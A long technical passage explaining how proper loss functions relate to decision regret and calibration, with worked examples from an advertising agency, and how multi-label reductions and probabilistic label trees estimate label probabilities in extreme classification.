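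For a yes-or-no decision, their addition is equivalent to the lump at the threshold. With the canonical link, an interval of scores maps to the estimate 0.04. The loss is smooth, but it is not strongly convex because it is linear on that interval. A decision rule that switches at the midpoint of the interval has a regret of at most twice the excess loss.

Such a loss still gives probability estimates, but its linear bound holds only at the threshold it was designed for. If the price of a click changes and the threshold moves to 0.0067, the agency has only the square-root bound until it retrains. Hinge loss is a more extreme example, since it has a linear bound for decisions at one half but, as Bao notes, gives no bound on |η − q| for errors of up to one half.

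### When few cases lie near the threshold

The square-root bound is also pessimistic when few items have probabilities near the threshold. Suppose no item has η within a distance t of c. A wrong decision then needs an error of at least t. Its cost |η − c| is at least t and at most |η − q|, so it is also at most (η − q)²/t. Averaging gives

mean decision regret ≤ (2/λ) × excess loss / t

This bound is linear in the excess loss. With t = 0.1 and an excess log loss of 0.0002, it is 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 from the general bound.

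Most problems have some items near the threshold. If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, at most a share 2t of the items lie within t of the threshold. Each of those adds at most t to the loss from wrong decisions, so together they add at most 2t². The rest add at most the amount above. For the same excess training loss of 0.0002, the limit on the total is smallest at t = 0.029, where it is about 0.005. In general, this smallest limit grows with the excess training loss to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2.

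Agarwal obtains similar exponents for ranking the items of one label, where the difficult cases are pairs of items with nearly equal probabilities. The exponent rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 as such pairs become rarer.

These results help only someone who knows how η is distributed around the threshold. The agency knows the distribution of its estimates q, but this may differ greatly from the distribution of η when the model is inaccurate.

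### The bound for a rare label

Consider a label that applies to one item in a thousand, and a model that has learned only this and returns 0.001 for every item. Its excess log loss is H(0.001) minus the average of H(η) over items. Since H is never negative, the excess is at most

H(0.001) = −0.001 ln 0.001 − 0.999 ln 0.999 = 0.0079

The excess reaches this value if the item determines the label completely, so that every η is 0 or 1. A model that ignores the item is then as far from the true probabilities as it can be.

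With an excess of 0.0079, the general bound limits the mean error to √(0.0079/2) = 0.063. The true mean error is at most 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002, so the bound is correct but more than 30 times too large. The mean error reaches this maximum when every η is again 0 or 1, with an error of 0.999 on one item in a thousand and 0.001 on the others.

At the agency's threshold of 0.04, the bound of 0.063 on mean regret gives no information. Even if the agency made the wrong decision on every page, buying whenever η is below 0.04 and declining whenever it is above, its mean regret would be at most 0.999 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 0.96 = 0.041. The model that always returns 0.001 never leads the agency to buy, so its mean regret is at most 0.001 × 0.96, or about 0.05 cents per display, while the bound allows 3.1 cents.

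Agarwal's ranking bound is even weaker here, because it divides the mean error by the product of the label's frequency and the frequency of its absence. For this label the bound is about 63, although ranking regret can never exceed 1.

The general bound is weak because it uses the constant λ = 4, the weight of log loss at a threshold of one half, where the weight is smallest. At a threshold of 0.001 the weight is 1,001. The bound therefore gives an error near zero the same small weight as an equal error near one half.

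### Bounds that use the weight near zero

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Proper Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) gives a bound for each loss and each threshold that avoids part of this problem. Suppose a decision at threshold c has regret α. Then η is either c + α or c − α, and q is on the other side of c. The loss regret is smallest when q is as close to η as possible, which is at c. So the loss regret is at least the smaller of regret(c + α, c) and regret(c − α, c), and no better bound is possible from α and c alone. The paper prints the larger of the two, which is not a valid lower bound unless one knows which mistake the model made.

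For log loss at c = 0.04, a decision regret of 0.01 requires a loss regret of at least 0.0012, six times the 0.0002 obtained with λ = 4. For the model that always returns 0.001, whose excess loss is 0.0079, this tighter bound limits the mean decision regret to 0.027 instead of 0.063. That is below the 0.041 the agency would lose by always deciding wrongly, but still 28 times the true maximum. Tan and Zhang extend Reid and Williamson's bounds to problems with several exclusive classes and unequal costs.

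Reid and Williamson's bound makes no assumption about how often the label applies, so it must allow for many items with η just above the threshold. A rare label cannot have many such items. One can use this fact by bounding the weight more carefully. Every threshold c between η and q is below η + q, so the log loss weight 1/(c(1 − c)) is above 1/(η + q) there, and therefore

regret(η, q) ≥ (η − q)² / (2(η + q))

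This is a relative-error bound, because the same error costs more when both probabilities are small. Averaging over items with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

mean |η − q| ≤ √(2 × excess loss × (mean η + mean q))

The mean of η is the label's frequency, and the agency can compute the mean of q from the model's output. The table applies both bounds to models that always return the label's frequency. The second column uses the average label frequency in Amazon-670K.

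| | Frequency 0.001 | Frequency 0.000008 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible excess log loss | 0.0079 | 0.00010 |
| General bound on the mean error | 0.063 | 0.0071 |
| Relative-error bound on the mean error | 0.0056 | 0.000057 |
| Largest possible mean error | 0.0020 | 0.000016 |

The general bound is about 31 times the largest possible error for the first label and about 450 times for the second. The relative-error bound is within a factor of four of the largest possible error for both labels. Like the general bound, it limits the decision regret at every threshold.

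Squared loss has no comparable bound, because its weight is the same at every threshold. The model that always returns 0.001 has an excess of at most 0.0005 under halved squared loss. If η is 0.001 on every item, a model that always returns 0.033, or 33 times η, also has an excess of about 0.0005. Under log loss, a model with an excess of 0.0079 on the same items could overestimate η by a factor of at most 11.

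Even the relative-error bound guarantees good estimates for rare labels only when the excess is very small. For a label with a frequency of 0.001, it guarantees a mean error of at most 10% of the frequency if the excess log loss is at most 0.0000025, assuming that the mean estimate matches the frequency. Under the general bound, the excess could be at most 0.00000002. A model that always returns the frequency can have an excess over 3,000 times larger than the relative-error bound allows, and a model trained on only a few positive examples of the label may not do much better.

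## Calibration of the fitted model and its cost at a threshold

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model trained on a strictly proper loss is not necessarily calibrated. The developers of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, claim otherwise for logistic regression in their user guide. A strictly proper loss has its minimum at the true probabilities η, which are always calibrated. But this guarantees only that no function of the item does better than η, and training searches a much smaller set of functions, which may not include η.

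Their counterexample has a single feature x. Half the cases are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3, and half are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1. So η is 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only return a sigmoid of a linear function of x, and even with unlimited data its best fit is about σ(1.45x). Half of the cases given 0.7 are positive, as are half of those given 0.3, but none of those given 0.1 are. A slope of zero would give every case 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.69 compared with 0.42 for the best fit, so minimising the loss selects the miscalibrated model.

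Flexible models can be miscalibrated for the opposite reason. Once a network separates the positive and negative training examples, it can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its estimates towards 0 and 1. It is then overconfident on new items. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical course of deep learning. Stopping earlier limits the overconfidence but leaves some useful features unlearned. Large networks trained in a single pass over a huge dataset are often well calibrated without any correction, but fine-tuning them over several passes tends to make them miscalibrated. An extreme classifier trained for many passes over a label's four positive examples is more like the fine-tuned networks.

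### When no simple correction would lower the loss

Let κ(q) be the frequency of positives among the cases that receive the estimate q. A model is calibrated if κ(q) = q for every q that it returns. Under a strictly proper loss, replacing q with κ(q) lowers the expected loss whenever the two differ, and no other function of q does better. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of its outputs would lower that loss. The constant estimate of 0.5 above is calibrated, although its loss is far from the minimum.

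Real models never pass it exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues look for a version that tolerates small errors. They allow only gradual corrections, which replace q with q + a(q), where a(q) never changes by more than q does (the 1-Lipschitz condition). Two nearby estimates then get similar corrections. The smooth calibration error, s, is the largest value of E[(y − q) a(q)] over all such functions a with values between −1 and 1, where y is 1 if the label is present and 0 otherwise. Let G be the largest reduction in expected loss that a gradual correction can achieve. For squared loss, halved as before,

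s²/2 ≤ G ≤ s

A correction a lowers the loss by E[(y − q) a(q)] − ½E[a(q)²]. The first term is at most s and the subtracted term is never negative, so G ≤ s. For the lower bound, let a be the function that attains s. The correction s·a lowers the loss by s² − ½s²E[a(q)²], which is at least s²/2 because a(q)² never exceeds 1, so G ≥ s²/2.

For log loss, the corrections act on the score, and the smooth calibration error s satisfies s ≤ √(G/2), where G is the most that a gradual correction could lower the loss. For example, if G is at most 0.0002 nats, s is at most 0.01.

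This suggests why many large networks are calibrated without being close to η. A few extra layers could carry out any gradual correction, so a developer would probably have found any easy gain of this kind by training longer or adding a layer. Błasiok and colleagues present this as an informal argument, but one version has a proof. Suppose training minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and correcting a model's outputs adds at most 1 to its complexity. Then G is at most λ, because otherwise the correction would have lowered the total. The argument does not cover logistic regression, since a corrected score is usually no longer linear in the features.

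The gap G concerns the expected loss on new items. If a network has memorised four positive examples of a label, a correction cannot reduce its loss on the training data but could still greatly reduce its expected loss.

### Calibration loss, grouping loss and noise

The expected loss of any model splits into three parts. For squared loss,

½E(y − q)² = ½E(q − κ(q))² + ½E(η − κ(q))² + ½E[η(1 − η)]

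The term with q − κ(q) is the calibration loss, and the term with η − κ(q) is the grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same estimate to items with different label probabilities. The last term is irreducible noise. The calibration and grouping losses add up to the excess loss of the previous section. For other proper losses, the three parts are the averages of regret(κ(q), q), regret(η, κ(q)) and H(η).

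Meteorologists split the Brier score in this way in the 1960s and 1970s, and Bröcker extended the method to all proper losses in 2009. Many writers combine grouping loss and noise into the refinement error, which Berta and colleagues show is equal to the loss left after the best possible correction of the outputs. In the logistic regression example, about 82% of the log loss is noise and 18% is calibration loss. The grouping loss is zero because cases with the same estimate have the same x.

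A model that always returns the label's overall frequency has no calibration loss, so all of its excess loss is grouping loss. Suppose an advert has η = 0.02 on half of the pages and η = 0.10 on the other half. One model returns 0.06 everywhere, and another returns 0.05 on the poor pages and 0.30 on the good ones. The table shows what each model costs the agency at a threshold of 0.04.

| | Always returns 0.06 | Returns 0.05 or 0.30 |
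|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss (squared loss) | 0 | 0.0102 |
| Grouping loss (squared loss) | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Regret per display, uncorrected | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Regret per display after the best correction | 0.5 cents | 0 |

With either model, the agency buys every page and wastes 1 cent on each poor one. The constant model's excess loss is about a thirteenth of the miscalibrated model's, but no correction can improve it because it predicts the same probability for every page. The miscalibrated model distinguishes the two kinds of page, so changing its predictions from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.30 to 0.10 removes the waste.

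### What miscalibration costs at a threshold

Calibration loss can be turned into a cost for a particular threshold c. Take all the cases with estimate q. If the decision can depend only on q, predicting the label is right for these cases when κ(q) is at least c. By the calculation in the first section, the wrong choice costs |κ(q) − c| more per case than the right one. Someone who trusts the estimate makes the wrong choice only when q and κ(q) fall on opposite sides of c. The calibration cost at c is therefore the average over all cases of

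|κ(q) − c| if q and κ(q) are on opposite sides of c, and 0 otherwise

Suppose 1,000 cases receive the estimate 0.4 and 550 of them are positive. At a threshold of 0.5 the label is not predicted, and the 550 missed positives cost 0.5 each, or 275 units. Predicting the label would cost 0.5 for each of the 450 negatives, or 225 units. The miscalibration therefore costs 50 units, which is 1,000 × |0.55 − 0.5|. At a threshold of 0.6 the miscalibration adds no cost, because 0.4 and 0.55 are both below 0.6 and lead to the same decision not to predict the label.

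*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula for any table of payoffs, and also proves that the best rule based on the estimate alone is to compare κ(q), instead of q, with c. If κ(q) never falls as q rises, moving the threshold on q works equally well. With the miscalibrated model in the table, the agency could keep the estimates of 0.05 and 0.30 and buy only above 0.1. But it has to know κ to set this threshold, and it would need a new one whenever a price changed, whereas estimates corrected once can be used at every price.

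The rest of the regret comes from grouping and depends on how the unobserved η varies among items with the same estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues bound it from below using the variance of η within such a group. Suppose κ(q) is above c. If every η in the group is also above c, the variance is at most (1 − κ(q))(κ(q) − c). If the variance is larger, some η are below c, and the regret is at least the excess over this limit. For the constant model the limit is 0.94 × 0.02 = 0.0188 and the variance is only 0.0016, so the lower bound is zero, although the true regret is 0.01, or half a cent. The bound is more useful when the variance is large and the threshold is near the middle of its range. In experiments on text, their estimates of the two parts of the regret identified the tasks where fine-tuning gained more than recalibration alone.

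The calibration loss of any proper loss is the integral over c of the calibration cost at threshold c, weighted by w(c). This follows because the sum over thresholds in the second section also holds with κ(q) in place of η.

### Why the average error can mislead

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average of |q − κ(q)|. The cost at any threshold c is at most the ECE, because |κ(q) − c| is smaller than |κ(q) − q| whenever c lies between q and κ(q). The cost can also be far less than the ECE. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who says 0.4 on half of the days and 0.6 on the other half, when the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but anyone with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as they would with the true frequencies.

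At low thresholds the ECE can rank two models in the wrong order. At a threshold of 0.04, an estimator that returns 0.9 where the frequency is 0.5 has an ECE of 0.4 but costs the agency nothing. One that returns 0.05 where the frequency is 0.01 has an ECE of 0.04 but costs 1.5 cents per display.

One response is to consider every possible user and report the worst outcome. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares a forecaster with a constant forecast of the overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the largest regret relative to this constant forecast under any bounded proper loss. In one of the paper's examples, the event happens half the time, and the forecaster always says 0 or 1, is right 80% of the time and makes equally many mistakes of each kind. The average squared error (not halved) is 0.2, against 0.25 for the constant forecast of 0.5. But for a user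 with a threshold of 0.1, a missed event costs 0.9 and a false alarm 0.1. The forecaster's mistakes cost this user 0.10 per forecast on average, while with the constant forecast the user would always predict the event, at an average cost of 0.05.

A low U-calibration error means only that trusting the forecasts is no worse than using the overall frequency. Hu and Wu consider forecasts of 0.25 for events that never happen and 0.75 for events that always do. These forecasts have zero U-calibration error, but a user who acts only when the forecast is at least 0.8 misses every event and would gain from correcting the forecasts.

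Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest gain that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could make if κ(q) replaced q. It is zero only for a calibrated forecaster, and it always lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE. The CDL is also between one and two times the calibration cost at the worst single threshold, so one can approximate it without searching all decision problems.

The CDL can be much smaller than the ECE when errors are spread over many values of q. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 equally spaced values equally often, and the true frequency is 0.1 away from each of them. The ECE is 0.1. For a user with a threshold of 0.5, only the fifth of forecasts within 0.1 of the threshold matter, and their average cost is 0.05. The cost at any threshold is therefore at most about 0.01, and the CDL at most about 0.02.

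A small smooth calibration error gives much less protection to a user with a fixed threshold. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe a label that applies to 75% of items and a model that returns slightly less than 0.75 when it applies and slightly more when it does not. If the two estimates are 0.749 and 0.751, the smooth calibration error is below 0.001, since a constant estimate of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated. But a user with a threshold of 0.75 gets every decision wrong, at a cost of 0.375 per item, and could avoid this cost entirely by reversing each decision. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) discusses a remedy, adding random noise to the estimates before deciding. In this example, the two estimates then lead to nearly the same mix of decisions, and the cost falls to about 0.19, the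 same as with the constant estimate.

### Measuring the cost from a finite sample

A measure is useful in practice only if we can compute its value reliably from a test set. If a model returns a different estimate for every item, each value of q occurs only once, so the observed frequency at that value is 0 or 1. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, consider a perfectly calibrated model whose estimates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Its true CDL is zero, but the CDL computed on a sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample. ECE has the same problem. Practitioners usually group nearby estimates into bins, but the result then depends on the choice of bins.

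Rossellini and colleagues avoid bins with the cutoff calibration error, the largest absolute value of E[(y − q)1{q ∈ I}] over all intervals I. A user with any threshold can gain at most twice this error from an order-preserving correction. Rossellini and colleagues exclude corrections that reverse the order, because these could lead to implausible decisions, such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The 2025 paper *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* extends the idea to other classes of correction and relates the difficulty of the problem to the VC dimension of the corrections' thresholds, the largest number of points they can split in every possible way.

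The cutoff error measured on n test items is within 22.4/√n of its true value with 95% confidence, which is 0.022 for a million items. Even if the measured error were zero, the guaranteed bound on the agency's regret would be 0.045, or over 2 cents per display, which is more than the display costs. The constant in the bound is conservative and the actual sampling error is probably much smaller, but the guarantee is of little use at thresholds near 0.04.

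Bairaktari and colleagues object that order-preserving corrections miss some real errors. They instead have the user round each estimate randomly up or down to a multiple of 1/m, so that its expected value equals the original estimate, and then decide as if the rounded number were true. Their measure, SCDL, is roughly the CDL of the rounded estimates, with m chosen to balance rounding error against miscalibration. For any problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, this user's loss relative to the best correction is at most four times the SCDL. The sampling error shrinks nearly as fast as 1/√n, and they prove that this rate is close to the best possible. In their experiments, SCDL had the smallest sampling variance in most settings. It also tracked decision losses when the best correction reversed the order of some estimates, whereas the cutoff error did not.

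Scaling payoffs from 0 to 1 makes the guarantee weak for rare labels. The agency's payoffs span 50 cents, from a loss of 2 cents to a gain of 48, so an SCDL of 0.02 guarantees only that the agency loses no more than 4 cents per display, twice the fee. As with the general regret bound of the previous section, an error that is small on an absolute scale may be many times the label's probability.

### Learned corrections to the link

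The usual way to fix a miscalibrated model is to keep its scores and learn a new inverse link from labelled data held out from training. Three methods are common.

Platt scaling replaces σ(v) with σ(αv + β) and chooses α and β to minimise log loss on the held-out items. Temperature scaling fits only α and fixes β at zero. Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency never falls as the score rises. It sorts the held-out items by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever their observed frequencies are in the wrong order, which gives a non-decreasing step function.

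Methods with fewer parameters can correct fewer kinds of error. Temperature scaling can repair a model trained on exponential loss whose scores are converted to probabilities with the ordinary sigmoid, because those scores only need doubling. But it always leaves an estimate of 0.5 unchanged, so it works poorly for rare labels whose estimates are ten times too high. To bring 0.01 down to 0.001, it must multiply scores by about 1.5, which turns 0.1 into 0.036 instead of 0.01. Platt scaling can correct such estimates almost exactly by subtracting 2.3 from every score.

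Platt scaling would change nothing in the example at the start of this section, because the logistic regression is already the best sigmoid of a linear function. Isotonic regression would learn the three correct values of 0, one half and 1. Rossellini and colleagues give a similar example where Platt scaling stays miscalibrated with unlimited data, and they prove that the cutoff error of isotonic regression shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any distribution. Their bound is again loose, at 0.35 for 10,000 held-out items and 95% confidence.

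*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. It ranked them by how much each improved a proper loss, which counts both the calibration gained and any damage to the model's ability to tell cases apart. Smooth corrections did better than methods based on bins, and general-purpose learners such as boosted trees were not competitive. With many exclusive classes, methods designed for several classes at once did much better than separate yes-or-no corrections. The largest problem had 1,000 classes, and none of the experiments used extreme multi-label data.

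For a rare label, the precision of a fitted correction depends more on the number of positives than on the number of items. A label with a frequency of 0.001 has about 10 positives among 10,000 held-out items, with a standard deviation of about 3, so even a single correction factor is uncertain by about 30%. With a tenth of the training items in Amazon-670K held out, the average label would have 0.4 positives among them, so a separate correction cannot be fitted for most labels.

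The alternative is to fit one correction to the pooled estimates for all labels. This provides plenty of data for the fit, and a strictly increasing correction cannot change which labels rank highest for an item. But it corrects only the average across labels. If a model returns 0.05 for two adverts whose click probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01, the pooled click frequency is 0.05 and the correction changes neither estimate. The agency then buys space for both and loses 1.5 cents on each display of the second. In the pooled data this error is grouping loss, although the estimates for each advert are miscalibrated when considered separately.

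### Refine first, then calibrate

A correction after training can remove much of the calibration loss, so training could concentrate on the refinement error. Berta and colleagues (2025) found that the two reach their minimums at different times. Developers usually stop at the training pass with the lowest loss on validation data, held-out items used to make choices during training. That pass is a compromise, because the calibration loss is already rising while the refinement error could still fall.

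They propose fitting a temperature after each pass and choosing the pass with the lowest validation loss after that correction. The corrected loss estimates the refinement error if temperature scaling removes most of the calibration loss. They prove that it removes all of the calibration loss in a simple model with two equally common classes and normally distributed features. When the classes are unbalanced, as they are for almost every label in extreme classification, the correction also needs an intercept, which makes it Platt scaling.

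They trained two image networks ten times on each of three datasets. Stopping on the corrected loss gave lower test log loss than stopping on the ordinary loss, even after temperature scaling of both models. The method also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results were noisier on smaller datasets, which suggests caution for labels with few positives, since a validation set provides little information about them with or without a correction.

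They also cite a 2021 finding by Wang and others that changing the training loss can improve calibration before a correction but not after it. If that holds more widely, the strictly proper asymmetric loss of Cheng and Vasconcelos might lose some of its calibration advantage once every model receives the same correction.

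## Estimating many labels at once

An extreme classifier has to estimate hundreds of thousands of label probabilities for each item. Developers usually split this task into simpler ones that a standard loss can handle, which researchers call a reduction. Some popular reductions produce outputs that are not label probabilities, no matter how well the model is trained.

### One yes-or-no problem per label

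The one-vs-all reduction gives each label its own score v_j, applies the same binary loss to every score and adds up the results. For an item with labels y_1 to y_m, each 1 or 0, the loss is

Σ_j [y_j ℓ_1(v_j) + (1 − y_j) ℓ_0(v_j)]

Averaging over the label sets that the item might have replaces each y_j with η_j:

Σ_j [η_j ℓ_1(v_j) + (1 − η_j) ℓ_0(v_j)]

Each score appears in only one term, so a model that can choose its scores freely can minimise each term separately. If the loss is strictly proper composite, the total is lowest when every v_j equals ψ(η_j), and the inverse link then returns every label probability. Estimating η_j does not require the labels to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on each other. *sigmoidF1* (2021) nevertheless describes reductions of this kind as assuming independence.

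This property is called consistency. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (2026) points out that consistency guarantees cover only a model that can represent any function and give no rate at which the errors shrink.

One-vs-all also depends on numerical estimates. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015) considers three exclusive classes with probabilities such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If each class's model returns only yes or no, the best answer for each is no, so the system has to guess and is wrong two times in three. If each model instead returns an estimate trained with squared loss, the system can pick the class with the largest estimate and is wrong 60% of the time, which is the best possible.

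The labels' regrets add up, as their losses do. Suppose a model for Amazon-670K has an excess log loss of 0.1 nats per item, summed over all 670,091 labels, and its estimates sum to 5.45 per item on average, as the true probabilities do. The general bound for strongly proper losses limits the sum of |η_j − q_j| over all labels to 183, which is uninformative because this sum can never exceed 10.9. The relative-error bound for log loss limits it to √(2 × 0.1 × 10.9), or about 1.5. This bound depends on the number of labels per item, not the total number of labels, so log loss still gives a useful guarantee when the label set is huge.

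The computation needed for one-vs-all grows with the number of labels. If a network describes each item with 500 numbers, scoring all the labels of Amazon-670K takes about 335 million multiplications per item. Full training also updates every label's vector for every item, although only about five labels apply to it.

### Softmax with a copy for each label

Softmax requires exactly one correct class per item. To use it with several labels, the pick-all-labels reduction makes one copy of the item for each label that applies and treats that label as the only correct class of its copy. *Optimistic bounds for multi-output prediction* (2020) writes the loss as

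Σ_j y_j ln(Σ_i e^(v_i − v_j))

This is the contrastive loss from the section on training losses, with every label as a competitor, so its best outputs are again each label's share of the item's total probability. To see why, let S be that total, which is also the item's expected number of labels, and let p_j be the softmax output for label j. The expected loss is

−Σ_j η_j ln p_j = −S Σ_j (η_j/S) ln p_j

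The numbers η_j/S add up to 1, so the sum on the right is the expected log loss for exclusive classes with these probabilities. Log loss is strictly proper for exclusive classes too, so the best output is p_j = η_j/S. Dividing by S keeps the order of labels within an item but can reverse the order across items.

For example, suppose two adverts on one page each have a click probability of 0.9, and the only advert that anyone clicks on a second page has a click probability of 0.5. A perfectly trained softmax returns 0.5 for each of the first two and 1 for the third. If the agency can afford only one display and chooses the highest output, it buys the advert least likely to be clicked. Applying an increasing function to the outputs cannot fix this, because it preserves their order.

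The output for the third advert is 1 because visits without a click have no label to copy and drop out of the loss, so this advert is the correct class in every copy from the second page. A separate model for S, which could be trained with squared error to predict the number of clicks per visit, would correct the outputs. With exact values of 1.8 and 0.5 for the two pages, multiplying each share by S gives back 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5.

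In *Multilabel reductions*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2019) studied how five common reductions relate to precision and recall among the top k labels. They warn that pick-all-labels scores are not calibrated across items, but say the reduction may do better than one-vs-all because its loss directly bounds the top-k loss. The reduction also scales well in theory, because the constant that describes its loss in *Optimistic bounds for multi-output prediction* depends on the largest number of labels per item, not on the total number of labels.

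Replacing softmax with yes-or-no losses on the same copies does not recover the values η_j. Menon and colleagues note that this puts more weight on negatives than ordinary one-vs-all does. An item with n labels has n copies, so each absent label counts as a negative n times, and each present label counts as a positive once and as a negative n − 1 times. On average over label sets, label j has positive weight η_j and negative weight S − η_j, so the best estimate is again η_j/S.

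### Picking one label at random

A simpler way to get one correct class per item is to choose one of its labels at random and ignore the others, as the text classification tool fastText does. Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues show in *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* (2018) that this heuristic can't recover label probabilities.

A label that appears in a set of n labels has a 1/n chance of selection. The model therefore learns

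η'_j = Σ_y (y_j/n(y)) P(y | x)

where the sum runs over all non-empty label sets y, and n(y) is the number of labels in y. Different label probabilities can lead to the same η'. If two labels always occur together, both have η = 1 and η' = 0.5. If exactly one of them occurs each time, with equal chances, both have η = 0.5 and η' = 0.5 again. Nothing computed from η' can tell these cases apart.

Unlike pick-all-labels, the heuristic can also rank labels in the wrong order. In Wydmuch and colleagues' counterexample, an item has only label 1 with probability 0.1, labels 1 and 2 together with probability 0.5, and only label 3 with probability 0.4.

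| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability η | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Share η/S (softmax with a copy for each label) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| η' (one label picked at random) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Label 1 is the most likely to be correct, but the heuristic ranks label 3 first. Label 3 never occurs with another label, so it is always selected when it applies, whereas label 1 is selected only half the time when label 2 also applies. Predicting label 3 instead of label 1 lowers expected precision by 0.2.

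The order is correct if the labels are independent given the item. To prove this, Wydmuch and colleagues compare two labels i and j with η_i ≥ η_j. Label sets that contain neither label add nothing to η'_i or η'_j, and those that contain both add the same amount to each. Each remaining set contains one of the two labels and can be paired with the set that has the other label instead. Under independence, the probability of the set with i minus that of the set with j is η_i − η_j times a non-negative factor. Both sets have the same size n, so η'_i cannot be smaller than η'_j.

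Labels are rarely independent in practice. For example, a document about bicycle repair is also likely to have the tag "cycling". Wydmuch and colleagues tested the effect of this dependence on synthetic data with 32 labels, in 50 runs per setting. With independent labels, the heuristic and a consistent method both reached a top-label precision of about 32.6%. With dependent labels, the consistent method reached 71.7% and the heuristic 70.7%, a small but statistically clear difference.

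The values η'_j are instead optimal for recall, the share of an item's labels that a system finds. A correct prediction on an item with n labels adds 1/n to its recall, so the expected contribution of label j is η'_j. In the counterexample, predicting label 3 gives an expected recall of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for label 1. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) describes versions of one-vs-all and pick-all-labels that divide each label by the item's number of labels. These avoid the randomness of random selection but have the same effect on average.

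### Probabilistic label trees

Trees can estimate η_j itself at a much lower cost than one-vs-all. A probabilistic label tree places the labels at the leaves of a tree and a yes-or-no model at every node. The root's model estimates the probability that the item has any label at all. The model at any other node v estimates p_v, the probability that at least one label under v applies, given that at least one label under v's parent does. Multiplying these probabilities from the root down to v gives η_v, the probability that at least one label under v applies:

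η_v = p_v × η_parent(v)

This is exact because any label under v is also under its parent. At the leaf for label j, the product is η_j.

Suppose that half of all visits to a page lead to a click on at least one advert. Of those visits, 20% include a click on a cycling advert, and of these, 30% include a click on the advert for bicycle lights. A visit then leads to a click on the lights advert with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03.

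Hierarchical softmax, an older method for exclusive classes, uses the same kind of product, but the probabilities of a node's children sum to 1. In a label tree the sum can exceed 1, because a visitor may click adverts in two branches. If every item has exactly one label, the two models are the same.

Separately trained nodes can also give estimates that sum to less than 1, which is impossible for the true probabilities. One can rescale them, but Jasinska-Kobus, Wydmuch and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Label Trees for Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2020) that trees work about as well, and often slightly better, without rescaling.

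### Which items train which nodes

Each node below the root trains only on items that have a label under its parent, because its probability is conditional on the item having such a label. For example, suppose a tree has four labels, and its root has a left child above labels 1 and 2 and a right child above labels 3 and 4. An item with only label 2 is a positive example for the root, the left child and leaf 2. It is a negative example for leaf 1 and the right child, and it is not used to train leaves 3 and 4. An item without labels is used only to train the root, as a negative example.

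Jasinska-Kobus and colleagues show that each item is a training example for at most 1 + (number of its labels) × (depth of the tree) × (largest number of children) nodes. A balanced binary tree for Amazon-670K has a depth of 20, so an average item is a training example for at most 219 nodes, compared with 670,091 models under one-vs-all. The tree alone doesn't save memory, since it has up to twice as many nodes as labels.

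This filtering also removes most of the imbalance between positives and negatives. If two tail labels with four positive examples each are the only children of a node, each leaf trains on at most eight items, at least half of them positive. But a model fitted to eight items will be imprecise. It may also have to predict for items unlike any of those eight, since almost all items have neither label. Its errors on such items do little harm as long as the nodes above it return small probabilities.

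The shape of the tree changes how hard each node's problem is, but not the true probabilities. Wydmuch and colleagues represent each label by the average features of its training items, split the labels into clusters of similar size, and repeat until the clusters are small, so that similar labels end up close together. On WikiLSHTC-325K, replacing a tree based only on label frequencies with a clustered one raised top-label precision from 42.8% to 58.7%, with everything else the same.

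Jasinska-Kobus and colleagues give an algorithm that adds leaves to the tree when new labels appear. At each node, it keeps an extra model that accumulates positive examples, and it uses this model to initialise new nodes. The resulting models are identical to those that incremental training would produce if the final tree were known from the start, so an agency could add new adverts without retraining from scratch.

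### Finding the best labels without scoring them all

A node's estimate is never larger than its parent's, because each step multiplies by a number of at most 1. A search can therefore skip everything below a node whose estimate is too low.

To find the k labels with the largest estimates, the search keeps a list of nodes it has reached and always expands the one with the highest estimate. In an example from Wydmuch's dissertation, the root of a four-label tree has an estimate of 1 and its children have 0.8 and 0.2. Expanding the first child gives two labels with estimates of 0.08 and 0.72. The 0.72 label is now highest on the list, and nothing under the other child can exceed 0.2, so the search returns this label without scoring the remaining two. The method always finds the exact top k for the given estimates, though in the worst case it visits the whole tree.

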